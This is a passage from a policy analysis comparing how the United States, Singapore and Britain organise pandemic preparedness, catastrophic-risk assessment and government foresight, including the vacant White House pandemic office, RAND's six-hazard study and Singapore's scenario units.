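The office stayed empty for about a year. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported in July 2026 that its staff had handed their response playbook to the NSC before they left, and that former officials did not know whether anyone followed it. During that year the country had a record measles outbreak, and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo was on its way to becoming the largest ever recorded. Health experts called the administration's response to outbreaks slow or inadequate.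 It is unclear how much of this a staffed office would have prevented, and some of the critics had worked in the office themselves.

The clearest harm was the delay of a policy that Trump himself wanted. In 2025 he ordered a pause in "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a germ more dangerous, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to write new rules. More than a year later the rules were unfinished. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible at the NSC and the science office. A standing office can help agencies settle slow disagreements like this one, over rules that no emergency makes urgent.

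Brenner, a former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), took charge of the office in early July 2026. Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, rejoined the NSC staff at about the same time. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner was there to help with the current outbreaks. Former officials thought highly of both appointees, but one former official objected that nobody could run the office as "an army of one".

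Brenner's position was far from the role the law envisages, which is an adviser to the president who can give direction to the health secretary, among others. She was on loan from that secretary's department, where she had been a senior counsellor to him, and could expect to return there. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update its strategies.

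KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by a health policy research group, listed Brenner as the office's director in mid-November and the separate post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November she became acting head of the FDA. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* names no successor at the pandemic office. If she keeps both jobs, the president's principal adviser on pandemics will also run one of the government's largest regulators.

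### What a statute can and cannot secure

A president who doesn't want the office can leave it empty without legal consequences. The law says that a director appointed by the president shall head the office, but it sets no deadline for the appointment and no minimum number of staff. Congress also set no minimum when it capped the NSC staff. Because the director doesn't need Senate confirmation, the president can fill the post quickly, but senators have no nominee to question and no hearing at which to ask why the post is empty. The federal time limits on acting officials don't apply either, since they cover only posts that require Senate confirmation.

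The reporting duties have the same weakness. The law places them on the director, so when the post is vacant, nobody is to blame for a missing report. The second biennial report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, days before Brenner arrived. The committees could have called other officials to explain, or held up money that the White House wanted for something else. A lawsuit would be much less likely to succeed, because a plaintiff would have to show that the lack of an adviser had caused a particular injury, and judges are reluctant to tell presidents whom to consult.

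The law preserves the office's duties, rank and seat on the council. The NSC directorate had no such protection, so Bolton could end it as a separate unit through a merger in 2018, and Biden had to set it up again. In 2026 the White House could put Brenner in charge of the existing office. The next president can appoint a director on the first day in office and ask Congress for money to hire staff.

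The statute also makes neglect easier to see. After 2018 Cameron and Morrison could argue in good faith about whether the directorate had closed, because no public document defined what it was supposed to be. That argument was no longer possible in 2025, when outsiders could compare the office's legal duties with its empty rooms. In July 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed freedom of information requests for records on pandemic planning and the director's post. A court ruled in 1996 that the freedom of information law does not cover the NSC's own records. The pandemic office has a weaker claim to that exemption because Congress set its duties, but it might still claim it because it is partly an advisory body.

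The Tower Commission, which investigated the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s, advised against writing rules for the NSC into law and trusted future presidents and advisers to correct themselves. Curlee thinks events since 2025 have proved this trust misplaced. The pandemic office suggests that replacing trust with a law would not have been enough, at least if the law set no budget, deadline or minimum staff.

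### The cyber director

The Office of the National Cyber Director had more of these protections. It too grew out of a decision by Bolton, who abolished the NSC's cybersecurity coordinator post the same month he merged the health directorate. A congressional commission named after Eisenhower's Project Solarium recommended a stronger replacement, and Congress created the office in a defence act that became law in January 2021. The Senate confirms its director, who may have up to 75 staff and reviews the departments' spending plans for cybersecurity. The infrastructure act of November 2021 gave it $21 million to get started.

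Biden appointed Anne Neuberger to an NSC post, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, in January 2021. The first national cyber director, Chris Inglis, did not arrive until that summer. Both could claim to lead on cyber policy, and news reports described friction between them until Inglis left in early 2023. Neuberger's team handled foreign governments, intelligence and the response to major attacks, while Inglis's office dealt with the security of federal networks, relations with companies and the national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. The law pointed towards this division by making the director responsible for advising the NSC and coordinating how departments carried out policy, but it could not stop a president from giving more attention to a rival official.

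Sean Cairncross, whom the Senate had confirmed, directed the office under Trump until November 2026. He clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how closely to supervise advanced AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change said that Trump supported removing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is acting director until the Senate confirms her, according to Isenstadt and Curi (2026) in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. Clayton is therefore coordinating policy while overseeing intelligence analysts who are supposed to stay out of it.

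The November plan to move the White House's cyber teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council also covers Davies's office, according to *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS that gives no completion date. The statute still guarantees that the office exists and that the Senate votes on its head, but the White House can decide whom it works under from day to day. The cyber office has still fared much better than the pandemic office, probably helped by its money, its confirmed director and its subject. Hackers attack American networks every week, so a president who left the post empty would soon have to explain why, whereas a pandemic may not come for years.

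## A legal duty without an office: the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, six days before the act that created the pandemic office. It requires the government to estimate the risk, over the next 30 years, of disasters that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction. Congress gave this work to existing departments, so there is no director to appoint and no office that a president can leave empty, but everyone who works on it also has other duties.

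### The committee that Congress dropped

Rob Portman of Ohio and Gary Peters of Michigan, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) on 23 June 2022. The bill would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. A senior representative of the president would have co-chaired the committee with a deputy head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads federal disaster relief. The national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, much of the cabinet and the chair of the Federal Reserve would have sent senior representatives.

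The president would also have had to submit the assessment to Congress. But the committee would not have been a dedicated office, because its members had departments to run and the bill gave the committee no staff of its own.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee amended the bill in August and approved it by voice vote. The amended text required a new assessment every ten years and turned a separate national strategy into an annex to existing emergency plans, but it kept the president's committee. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate report that accompanied the bill on 13 December, also described the president's committee. A different version became law ten days later as part of the annual defence act, so the report does not explain the change.

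The enacted text, in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA responsible for the assessment.

| | Senate bill, June 2022 | Act, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to Congress | The president | The secretary of homeland security |
| Who does the work | A new interagency committee | The department and FEMA, coordinating with 16 sets of officials |
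| National security adviser | Sends a senior representative | Sends a senior representative |
| Intelligence chiefs | On the committee | Not named |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 10 years |
| Repeat of the assessment | None | Every 10 years |
| Review of plans to keep government running | Within 180 days of the assessment | None |
| Plan for helping civilians | Public, due within a year | No deadline, no duty to publish |

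The NSC had a small part in both the bill and the Act. Under the bill, its representative would have worked with a co-chair who spoke for the president and could have taken a finding to the cabinet. The Act gives that job to the homeland security secretary, who has no statutory seat on the NSC. It requires the report to go to four committees of Congress but does not require anyone to send it to the council or put it on the council's agenda.

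It is odd that Congress dropped the intelligence chiefs, because the senators' report had cited an intelligence study, the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*, on existential risk to justify the bill. Congress also dropped a review of whether intelligence collection and early warning systems were good enough to detect such threats. The secretary may still consult anyone else who seems appropriate, but the Act gave the National Intelligence Council, which wrote *Global Trends*, no right to take part.

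### What the Act requires

The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events severe enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. The Senate bill's definition of catastrophic risk also mentioned events that would destroy civilisation. Leaving that out changes little, since such events would also harm civilisation.

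According to the U.S. Code, the secretary's report must include:

- experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences;
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats;
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- an account of what makes the risks hard to assess, and how research or money could help;
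- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years;
- proposals for better assessments and for new laws.

The Act also requires the secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. Such plans guide agencies in working together after an incident, according to FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*. The annex must explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation, health services and public safety after a catastrophe.

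The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, perhaps including power, transport and hospitals. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function, that the disaster has exceeded what those governments could manage under the ordinary relief laws, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help much for some other reason.

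FEMA must lead an exercise to test the annex within a year of the secretary adding it. Within a year of the exercise, the secretary must report to Congress on how it went. The secretary must also recommend preparations and any new powers agencies need. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex. The June bill would have required the strategy within a year, and the August amendment removed that date. If the department never writes the annex, the deadlines for the exercise and the report never take effect.

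The Act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. If the Energy Department declines to plan for a long national blackout, the secretary can repeat the request or take the matter to the White House. A committee under the president's representative would have had more influence from the start.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The first report was due on 23 December 2023. The department and FEMA gave the analysis to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. RAND announced the finished study about ten months after the deadline, in a newsletter of 31 October 2024 titled *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*. Its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's official position, and it is unclear whether the secretary sent Congress a separate report.

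*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. These match the examples in the Act, except that the Act refers to "emerging technologies" rather than AI. The team took that term to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

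The researchers searched databases for unclassified studies of each hazard and did not run new models or use secret intelligence. They summarised what they found about each hazard's causes, likelihood and consequences, and how the risk might change over the next decade, then listed ways to reduce it. A separate group handled each hazard, and the kinds of evidence differed greatly. The asteroid group could sort objects by size and estimate how often each size strikes. It also worked through a scenario in which a fairly small asteroid hits a medium-sized American city. The volcano group used the geological record, and the nuclear group collected existing estimates of the chance of war.

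| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
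| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemic | Human behaviour is making outbreaks likelier | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs | Rising |
| Supervolcano | About one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear when, where or with what global effect | Steady or falling |

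Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing. They attributed this to the pace and nature of technological change, weak international governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and hazards that make one another worse. In their summary, they name human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of a large asteroid or comet impact.

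Some of the ratings convert easily to the 30-year period Congress asked about. One supereruption every 15,000 years means a chance of roughly 1 in 500 over 30 years. The chance of a strike over the same period by an asteroid or comet about three kilometres wide, which would devastate the whole planet, is about 3 in a million. The nuclear estimates differ too much to convert this way. The total of the six risks would depend almost entirely on the choice of nuclear war expert and a guess about AI.

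This probably explains the main gap in the study. The Act asked for estimates of the combined risk over 30 years, but Willis and colleagues did not take on that task, and their summary gives no total. Their methods chapter includes a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Leaving out a figure that would have looked more precise than the evidence allowed was reasonable, but it left Congress without the number it had listed first. The study also omits some threats. For example, it does not assess severe solar storms, although it uses them to illustrate how officials might manage a risk.

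The AI findings reflect what researchers knew in 2024. Willis and colleagues wrote that AI could amplify the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave humans without control over their own affairs. They listed possible precautions, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They listed no measures for response and recovery because the ways an AI catastrophe might unfold were too uncertain. The Act does not require another assessment until December 2033. A ten-year gap suits asteroids and volcanoes, whose frequency hardly changes, but is far too long for AI.

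Outside reaction to the study was modest. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies climate policy, called it well done in a review for AEI, a Washington think tank, and stressed that it did not treat climate change as an existential risk. He is right, but he described the climate risks as local and regional, whereas Willis and colleagues allowed for catastrophic outcomes if warming passed 4°C.

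### After the assessment

As of late 2026, neither the department nor FEMA appears to have published an annex, the results of an exercise or a set of recommendations under the Act. They may have done some of this work privately, since Congress dropped the bill's requirement that the strategy be public. A national exercise would have been harder to keep quiet than an annex, because it would probably have involved many state and local officials.

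It is also unclear whether any NSC paper or presidential decision has cited the RAND study. Most NSC papers are secret, and an NSC official could have used the study without citing it. But the Act gave the council's staff no particular reason to read it.

FEMA is responsible for the exercise, but on the fourth day of his second term Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). A council he appointed to review the agency published its final report in May 2026 after months of delay, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* noted. FEMA's managers therefore had to plan for more than a year without knowing what would become of the agency. That may help explain the lack of visible progress since January 2025, but the Act was already two years old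 by then.

### Duplication and paperwork

The bill's supporters argued that the government's work on extreme risks was scattered. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, made this case in August 2022 in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. They acknowledged that the health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department works on arms control and the Pentagon studies emerging technology. But they argued that each agency has its own priorities and budget, and that nobody had ever assessed all the risks together.

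A sceptic could take the same list as evidence that a new assessment would duplicate existing work. The RAND study partly supports this view, since most of it is six separate summaries of published research. A NASA scientist would have learned little from the chapter on asteroids. The study's comparison of the hazards is more original. Officials who fund research could see from it that the evidence is weakest for engineered germs and AI, and that several hazards share causes no single agency handles. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) recommended treating such risks together in this way, including research into the conditions that make many of them worse at once.

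The charge of duplication is weaker for the annex. FEMA already had a *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008), but under that plan local and state responders act first, and federal agencies step in when the disaster is too much for them. The annex required by the Act must cover the case where those responders have largely stopped functioning and the Army cannot help. Planners could prepare for that case without first settling how likely a nuclear war is, because people need water whatever caused the pumps to fail. This makes the annex more useful than the estimates, but it is the part for which Congress set no deadline.

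Another objection is that the Act produces documents that change nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* anticipated the complaint of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and replied that the stakes were too high to take chances. It compared the $16 trillion that Covid-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent another pandemic. Those figures are a good argument for funding prevention, but the Act provides no money, and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the Senate bill would cost to carry out. The Federation also wanted the government to update and test its plans regularly, but nothing public suggests that the department has tested the annex.

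The Act's operational duties begin once a catastrophe has happened or looks close. They include alerting the public and stockpiling essential goods, but none would make a war or a pandemic less likely. Some supporters expected more. JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, described the law as an order to act on prevention as well as preparation. They also called it the first time a country had undertaken a detailed analysis of these risks, and that analysis did follow.

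Congress removed the part of the bill that Carson and Rogers valued most. They wanted the assessment to feed a review of the plans for keeping the government running through a disaster, from bunkers to emergency communications, which they called the "last line of defense". The review would have given the assessment users, since the officials who already maintain those plans could have checked them against its findings. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, an announcement of the bill's progress, listed this review first among the new committee's uses. Congress removed that committee too.

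The experience is a warning for proposals such as Grenoble's call for legally required long-range reports. The RAND study shows that a legal duty can produce an analysis, although this one was late and omitted a required estimate. The steps meant to follow it depended on a department that had no deadline, no extra money and no power over other departments. Congress could fix the first problem by setting a date for the annex, which would also trigger the deadlines for the exercise and the report on its results.

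## Singapore's horizon scanning and foresight units

Singapore's government gave long-range work to small standing units in the Prime Minister's Office, whereas the American act of 2022 gave it to departments that already had other jobs. Singapore also tied its units to the ministries' annual planning and budget cycle. Officials in these units write scenarios, as the American analysts behind *Global Trends* did. They also do horizon scanning, which means searching news, research and data for early signs of trouble or opportunity.

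### From arms purchases to national identity

Singapore's foresight work began as an experiment in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s. *Conversations for the Future* (2011), an official history by the Public Service Division, says the ministry had to look 10 to 15 years ahead when it bought equipment, much further than most agencies. Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary there, wrote a paper recommending Royal Dutch Shell's scenario method, and Singaporean officials went to London to learn it from Shell's planners.

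In 1993 the government approved the method for general use, and in 1995 it moved the work to a new Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister. As the work moved through the government, its subject shifted from defence towards social questions (Kuah 2013). The office's first National Scenarios, in 1997, were mostly about whether Singaporeans felt they belonged to Singapore. They did not anticipate the Asian financial crisis, which broke out the same year.

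Later scenarios also did not anticipate the attacks of September 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. Ho came to think the method relied too much on extending present trends and allowed too little for sudden shocks. A full exercise also took about two years, and the team had few chances to update it during that time.

### The security secretariat and its scanning programme

In 2002 Singapore announced arrests of members of Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian terrorist group. A major review of national security followed, and in 2004 the government created the National Security Coordination Secretariat (NSCS) in the Prime Minister's Office to plan security policy and coordinate the agencies. Singapore has no body called a national security council. The closest equivalent under the 2004 framework was a committee of the ministers for defence, home affairs and foreign affairs, which the Secretariat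 supported.

The Secretariat launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in the same year. According to SMU (2007), a Singapore university, the programme's best-known product was software that helped analysts pick up "weak signals" of worrying trends. One source of inspiration was John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, who in 2002 was running a Pentagon project called Total Information Awareness. He wanted to link vast numbers of databases and search them for signs of terrorism, but Congress ended the project's funding in 2003 over privacy concerns.

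That origin has made some people suspicious of the Singaporean version. The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*, from an exhibition about technology and privacy, describes it as a nationwide programme for collecting and analysing information. Public descriptions do not make clear which data the system held. The university let students use the software in a pilot, so that version, at least, probably did not rely on secret files about individuals.

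In January 2012 the programme reorganised into three centres. One wrote about emerging risks, one trained officials and worked with ministries on projects, and one developed the software. The programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, a naval officer, told Brockmann for *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (2013) that his hardest task was getting people to take part. Many officials agreed that the work was useful but were "too caught up with the here-and-now" to do it.

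### The Centre for Strategic Futures

The second unit also started among the security coordinators, where officials developed the idea of a "Centre for Strategic Anticipation" in December 2008. It opened in early 2009 as the Centre for Strategic Futures, inside the civil service's central policy office. Its founders wanted to bring together the scenarios, the horizon scanning and a government-wide risk register. The first version of that register had covered so many connected problems that some senior officials called it a "spaghetti bowl", and later versions kept only risks serious enough to threaten national interests.

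The Centre has about ten staff, according to *Futures Thinking in the Singapore Government* (Johari and Wee, 2024), a presentation by two officials. It researches subjects that no ministry is responsible for, writes the National Scenarios, and trains more than a hundred officials a year. By 2017, over a dozen agencies were doing their own foresight work. The food safety agency, for example, started scanning in 2010 after Chinese producers were found to have put melamine, an industrial chemical that nobody had expected to find in food, in milk powder.

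| | Horizon scanning programme | Centre for Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2004 | 2009 |
| Parent body | National Security Coordination Secretariat | Civil service policy office, then the Strategy Group from 2015 |
| Main subject | Risks to national security | Any long-term issue, especially neglected ones |
| Main products | Software, bulletins, training, projects with agencies | National Scenarios, lists of emerging issues, training |

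The Centre for Strategic Futures called the scanning programme its "sister unit" in a second official history, *Conversations for the Future* (2017). The division of subjects was loose in practice. Chew's office studied cybercrime with Interpol, which fits its security mandate, but it also worked with the Housing Development Board on how people felt about housing and with the education ministry on meritocracy in schools.

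### How officials built the 2017 scenarios

The Centre documented its 2017 exercise, which looked ahead to 2035, in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The team began by interviewing senior decision-makers about the trends they expected and what they took for granted. It showed some of them an early list of trends and noted which ones they disputed, since a strong objection could reveal an assumption worth testing.

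More than 80 officials from different agencies then researched the "driving forces", the trends most likely to shape Singapore. They separated forces that would operate in any plausible future, such as ageing, from those that could go either way, such as other countries becoming more nationalist and trading less.

The Centre put each force on a card with a summary of the present situation, the main uncertainties and some possible consequences for Singapore. Officials across the government discussed and ranked the cards while the team was still writing, whereas in earlier exercises they had mostly seen finished scenarios. Facilitators could also ask about the cards that ranked lowest, in case everyone was overlooking the same problem.

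The Centre combined the uncertain forces into three versions of Singapore in 2035. It made a video in which a 29-year-old named Adam takes a taxi ride in each version, and a game in which officials played ordinary citizens with limited money and social connections. No player could get the best opportunities alone. These were expensive and exclusive in one version, abroad in another, and appeared and vanished without warning in the third. More than a thousand officials played the game, and one social agency adapted it to show how people might lack the skills for future jobs.

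At the last stage, ministries test their plans against the scenarios. Chew called this "wind-tunnelling" a strategy. If a housing plan worked in only one of the three scenarios, for instance, the ministry would want to know how it could change the plan in the other two.

### "Hotel Singapore" and the ministries' plans

The clearest documented case of a scenario influencing a ministry's plans dates from 1997. While preparing that year's scenarios, officials noticed that the country's leaders thought a great deal about economics and foreign policy and less about national identity. One scenario, "Hotel Singapore", therefore described a rich, cosmopolitan city whose citizens behaved like hotel guests and felt little attachment to it. Another, "A Home Divided", described people more loyal to their own communities than to the country.

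Ministers had given interviews for the exercise, and the team presented its work to senior decision-makers at several points. The government then approved a process called "Scenarios to Strategy", which required every ministry to review its strategies against the National Scenarios. No American long-range report has come with such a requirement. Officials later linked the scenarios to budgeting. Each ministry sets its own priorities within a capped block budget, and the government-wide planning around those budgets takes the scenarios and the risk register into account. In slides on Singapore's risk management, Ng (2013) likewise describes scenario planning as part of the annual planning and budget cycles.

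The ministries' reviews are not public, so it is hard to tell whether any ministry changed its plans. As an example of the scenarios' influence, the Centre cites the National Volunteer and Philanthropy Centre, which the government set up to promote volunteering a few years after the 1997 scenarios. The connection is plausible, but the government was also consulting the public about national identity in those years, through a committee called Singapore 21, and might have created the body anyway.

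The Centre also calls the discussions of its 2010 scenarios "prescient". One of them, "Brittle Red Dot", described a Singapore in which hostility to foreigners had destroyed trust among communities and in institutions. Immigration was a major complaint at the May 2011 election, when the ruling party won its lowest share of the vote since independence. Ministers then tightened the rules on foreign workers considerably. The scenario identified the right problem, but voters probably did more to make ministers act on it.

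### Who runs the units in 2026

The Centre for Strategic Futures moved in July 2015 to the new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, where it remains. According to Global Government Forum's *Changes announced among Singapore's most senior civil servants* (2016), the Strategy Group was meant to help the prime minister and cabinet set priorities. The Centre's current official profile, *Who We Are*, lists Charlene Han as director of both futures and strategic planning, and Terence Poon as head of the Centre. Han's strategic planning team organises the system in which ministries align their work with national priorities, so she is responsible for both the long-range analysts and the process they are trying to influence.

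The two units' parent bodies now answer to the same official. Chan Heng Kee became permanent secretary for national security and intelligence coordination in December 2025, and the Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) announced that he would also be head of the civil service and permanent secretary for strategy from 1 April 2026. His predecessor, Leo Yip, had held the same combination of posts for most of the previous eight years. Chan can therefore receive conflicting assessments of a risk from Strategy Group analysts and security planners.

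The scanning programme has almost certainly not survived in its original form. It was active in July 2017, when its symposium brought foresight specialists to Singapore (McGuinness 2017). According to the Secretariat's current website, NSCS still works with agencies to anticipate new security risks, but neither the website nor the Centre's account of its own history names the programme. The government does not appear to have announced a closure, so the software or some of the staff may continue under another name.

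An NSCS job advertisement for an *Assistant Director (Strategic Planning)*, which closed in March 2026, gives the best idea of what replaced the 2004 programme. It describes a team that "hunts for Singapore's cross-cutting vulnerabilities", builds a shared picture of risks and brings agencies together to reduce them. Its examples include economic security, digital security and excessive dependence on a few suppliers. The team looks for existing weaknesses, whereas the 2004 programme looked for faint signs of future surprises. Its work is easier to turn into a plan, because an agency can find a second supplier without predicting when the first will fail. But this leaves the search for unfamiliar dangers mainly to the Centre.

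### What the evidence of success is worth

Most accounts of the units' achievements come from people who ran them. Ho introduced scenario planning, promoted horizon scanning and is still the Centre's senior adviser. These insiders are often candid. Johari and Wee, for example, list as one difficulty that foresight's impact is "hard to observe" because its effects are long delayed.

*The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore* (Choo and Fergnani, 2021) draws on interviews with 11 senior insiders and a review of published work to explain why the government took up foresight. It gives most weight to a few determined officials who won over technocrats concerned with steady economic growth by appealing to Singapore's sense of vulnerability. Britain's Government Office for Science published a comparison of foresight in eight countries, including Singapore,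 that used existing literature and interviews to draw lessons about building such systems. Neither study measured whether Singapore's decisions had improved, and both relied partly on the same small circle of practitioners.

Epidemics are the best available test of Singapore's foresight work. The 2011 official history credits the country's vigorous response to the H1N1 flu of 2009 to its experience of SARS. This is an awkward admission in a book about foresight, since it means that the government learned more from a real epidemic than from its scenarios.

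Singapore's preparations for Covid-19 had mixed results. The country had diversified its food suppliers and opened a national infectious diseases centre in 2019. But the virus spread rapidly through the crowded dormitories of foreign workers, who made up the great majority of the country's cases in 2020. Shashi Jayakumar and Adrian Kuah, in RSIS's *Limits to Strategic Foresight* (2020), described the dormitory outbreaks as a lapse in judging the size of a risk, and doubted that any scanning system could have foreseen the pandemic in detail. The outbreaks were a more serious failure than not predicting the pandemic, because officials already knew how many people lived in the dormitories and how closely together.

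### Dissent from inside the Prime Minister's Office

Jayakumar and Kuah also objected to the whole arrangement. They argued that any government will accept only a limited number of inconvenient findings, especially from its own staff, and that a group created to counter groupthink can develop groupthink itself. Concentrating foresight at the centre is efficient but creates a "single point of failure". They wanted independent groups in universities, think tanks and charities to interpret the same signals and sometimes contradict the government.

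The Centre says it keeps "a degree of independence" from the daily concerns of policy units while staying close enough to be heard. It borrows a description of Shell's scenario team, saying it must be "tolerated but not embraced". Johari and Wee describe foresight as a "safe space" and the Centre as a neutral party. The Centre also interviews people outside government and appoints outside fellows, who currently include the historian Adam Tooze and the science fiction writer Ken Liu.

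One of the Centre's procedures addresses the problem more directly. When it drew up its early lists of emerging issues, senior officials voted to rank each one by its likelihood, its impact on Singapore and how badly it would catch agencies off guard. The last criterion raises the ranking of uncomfortable subjects, and the Centre kept watching the issues that were not selected. But the officials were judging the readiness of the public service they helped lead, and agency heads have little reason to reveal weaknesses.

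Chew's experience also supports the critics. He said that many foresight ideas are counter-intuitive, that mainstream policymakers will not back them, and that support from the top is then "imperative". Such support helps ideas that interest top leaders but are unpopular lower down, but it does not protect an analyst whose finding embarrasses those leaders. Outsiders cannot easily count how often that has happened, because the full scenarios and the ministries' responses are mostly confidential.

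Independent alternatives to the government's foresight units are weak. Choo and Fergnani found foresight underdeveloped in Singapore's universities and companies, and attribute this partly to its origins as a government tool. The Institute of Policy Studies, a university think tank, ran a scenario project named Prism, which IPS Commons' *Governance of a City-State* calls the first large national exercise outside the government. It included artists, business people, civil society groups and new citizens, and some of the conversations were "discomfiting". However, Chew described his office working with the same institute on a very similar project. Ho sits on the board of governors of RSIS, where Jayakumar worked when he and Kuah published their criticism. This connection did not prevent the criticism, but it shows how closely the government and its critics are linked.

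### What another country could copy

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so John and MacAskill's worry that governments cannot bind their successors matters less there than in Washington, where a new president can close an office that the last one opened. But Chew's colleagues, few of whom expected a change of government, were still too busy with current work to give long-term issues enough attention.

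Singapore's small size also helps. It has 16 ministries and about six million people, and a meeting of a few dozen can include most of those who run the country. They also tend to know one another's work, because the civil service moves senior officials between ministries. Chan had led the ministries of health, social development and defence before he took charge of both strategy and security coordination. Chng Kai Fong, another permanent secretary, once spent two years at Shell. Officials with careers like these have seen problems from several sides and have probably encountered scenario planning before, which is a large advantage for a unit of ten people that cannot give orders.

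The "Scenarios to Strategy" rule would be easier to copy than the career system behind it. An American president could direct every department to test its plans against a common set of futures and report the results to the NSC. Repeating the exercise would be harder because Singapore renews its scenarios every three to five years, and an American detailee who worked on the first set would usually have left the NSC staff before work on the next one began.

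## Britain's debate over a government chief risk officer

Singapore requires its ministries to test their plans against shared scenarios. Britain gave its departments a shared list of dangers, but the officials who compiled it had no power to check whether departments had prepared for them. Two proposals in 2021 recommended addressing this with a government chief risk officer, a post borrowed from banks and insurers. Ministers welcomed the proposals' account of the problem and some of their solutions, but left out the independent scrutiny on which both proposals depended.

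### How Britain assessed its risks

The National Security Council that David Cameron set up in 2010 had a secretariat in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Part of that secretariat, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, dealt with emergencies such as floods, power cuts and epidemics. Every two years it compiled the classified National Security Risk Assessment and then a public version, the National Risk Register.

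The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the procedure. Departments identified risks in their own fields. For each one they wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad outcome still plausible enough to plan for, and scored its likelihood and impact from one to five, with each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. Expert groups, chief scientific advisers and the deputy national security advisers reviewed the results before ministers approved them. The 2019 edition contained about 130 risks.

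Likelihood meant the chance that the event would happen within two years. A disaster that strikes once a century on average has about a 2 per cent chance of happening in two years and a 14 per cent chance in 15 years, a difference of almost a full point on this scale. A longer period would raise every rare risk by a similar amount, so it would hardly change their order, but it would bring them closer to events such as floods, which are nearly certain in any two years. The short period was even worse for dangers that build up slowly, such as resistance to antibiotics, because two years of growth can look harmless.

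Each risk then went to a "lead government department", whose secretary of state became responsible for preparing for it. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could offer help and apply pressure, but it could not audit a department's plans or make departments work together. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, described the approach to the committee as "carrot rather than stick". Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, gave pandemics as an example of the result, saying that the health department led on them and the education department had no specific policy for one.

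Ministers could have discussed such gaps in the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, which signed off the 2019 assessment. The government suspended the subcommittee in July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached Britain.

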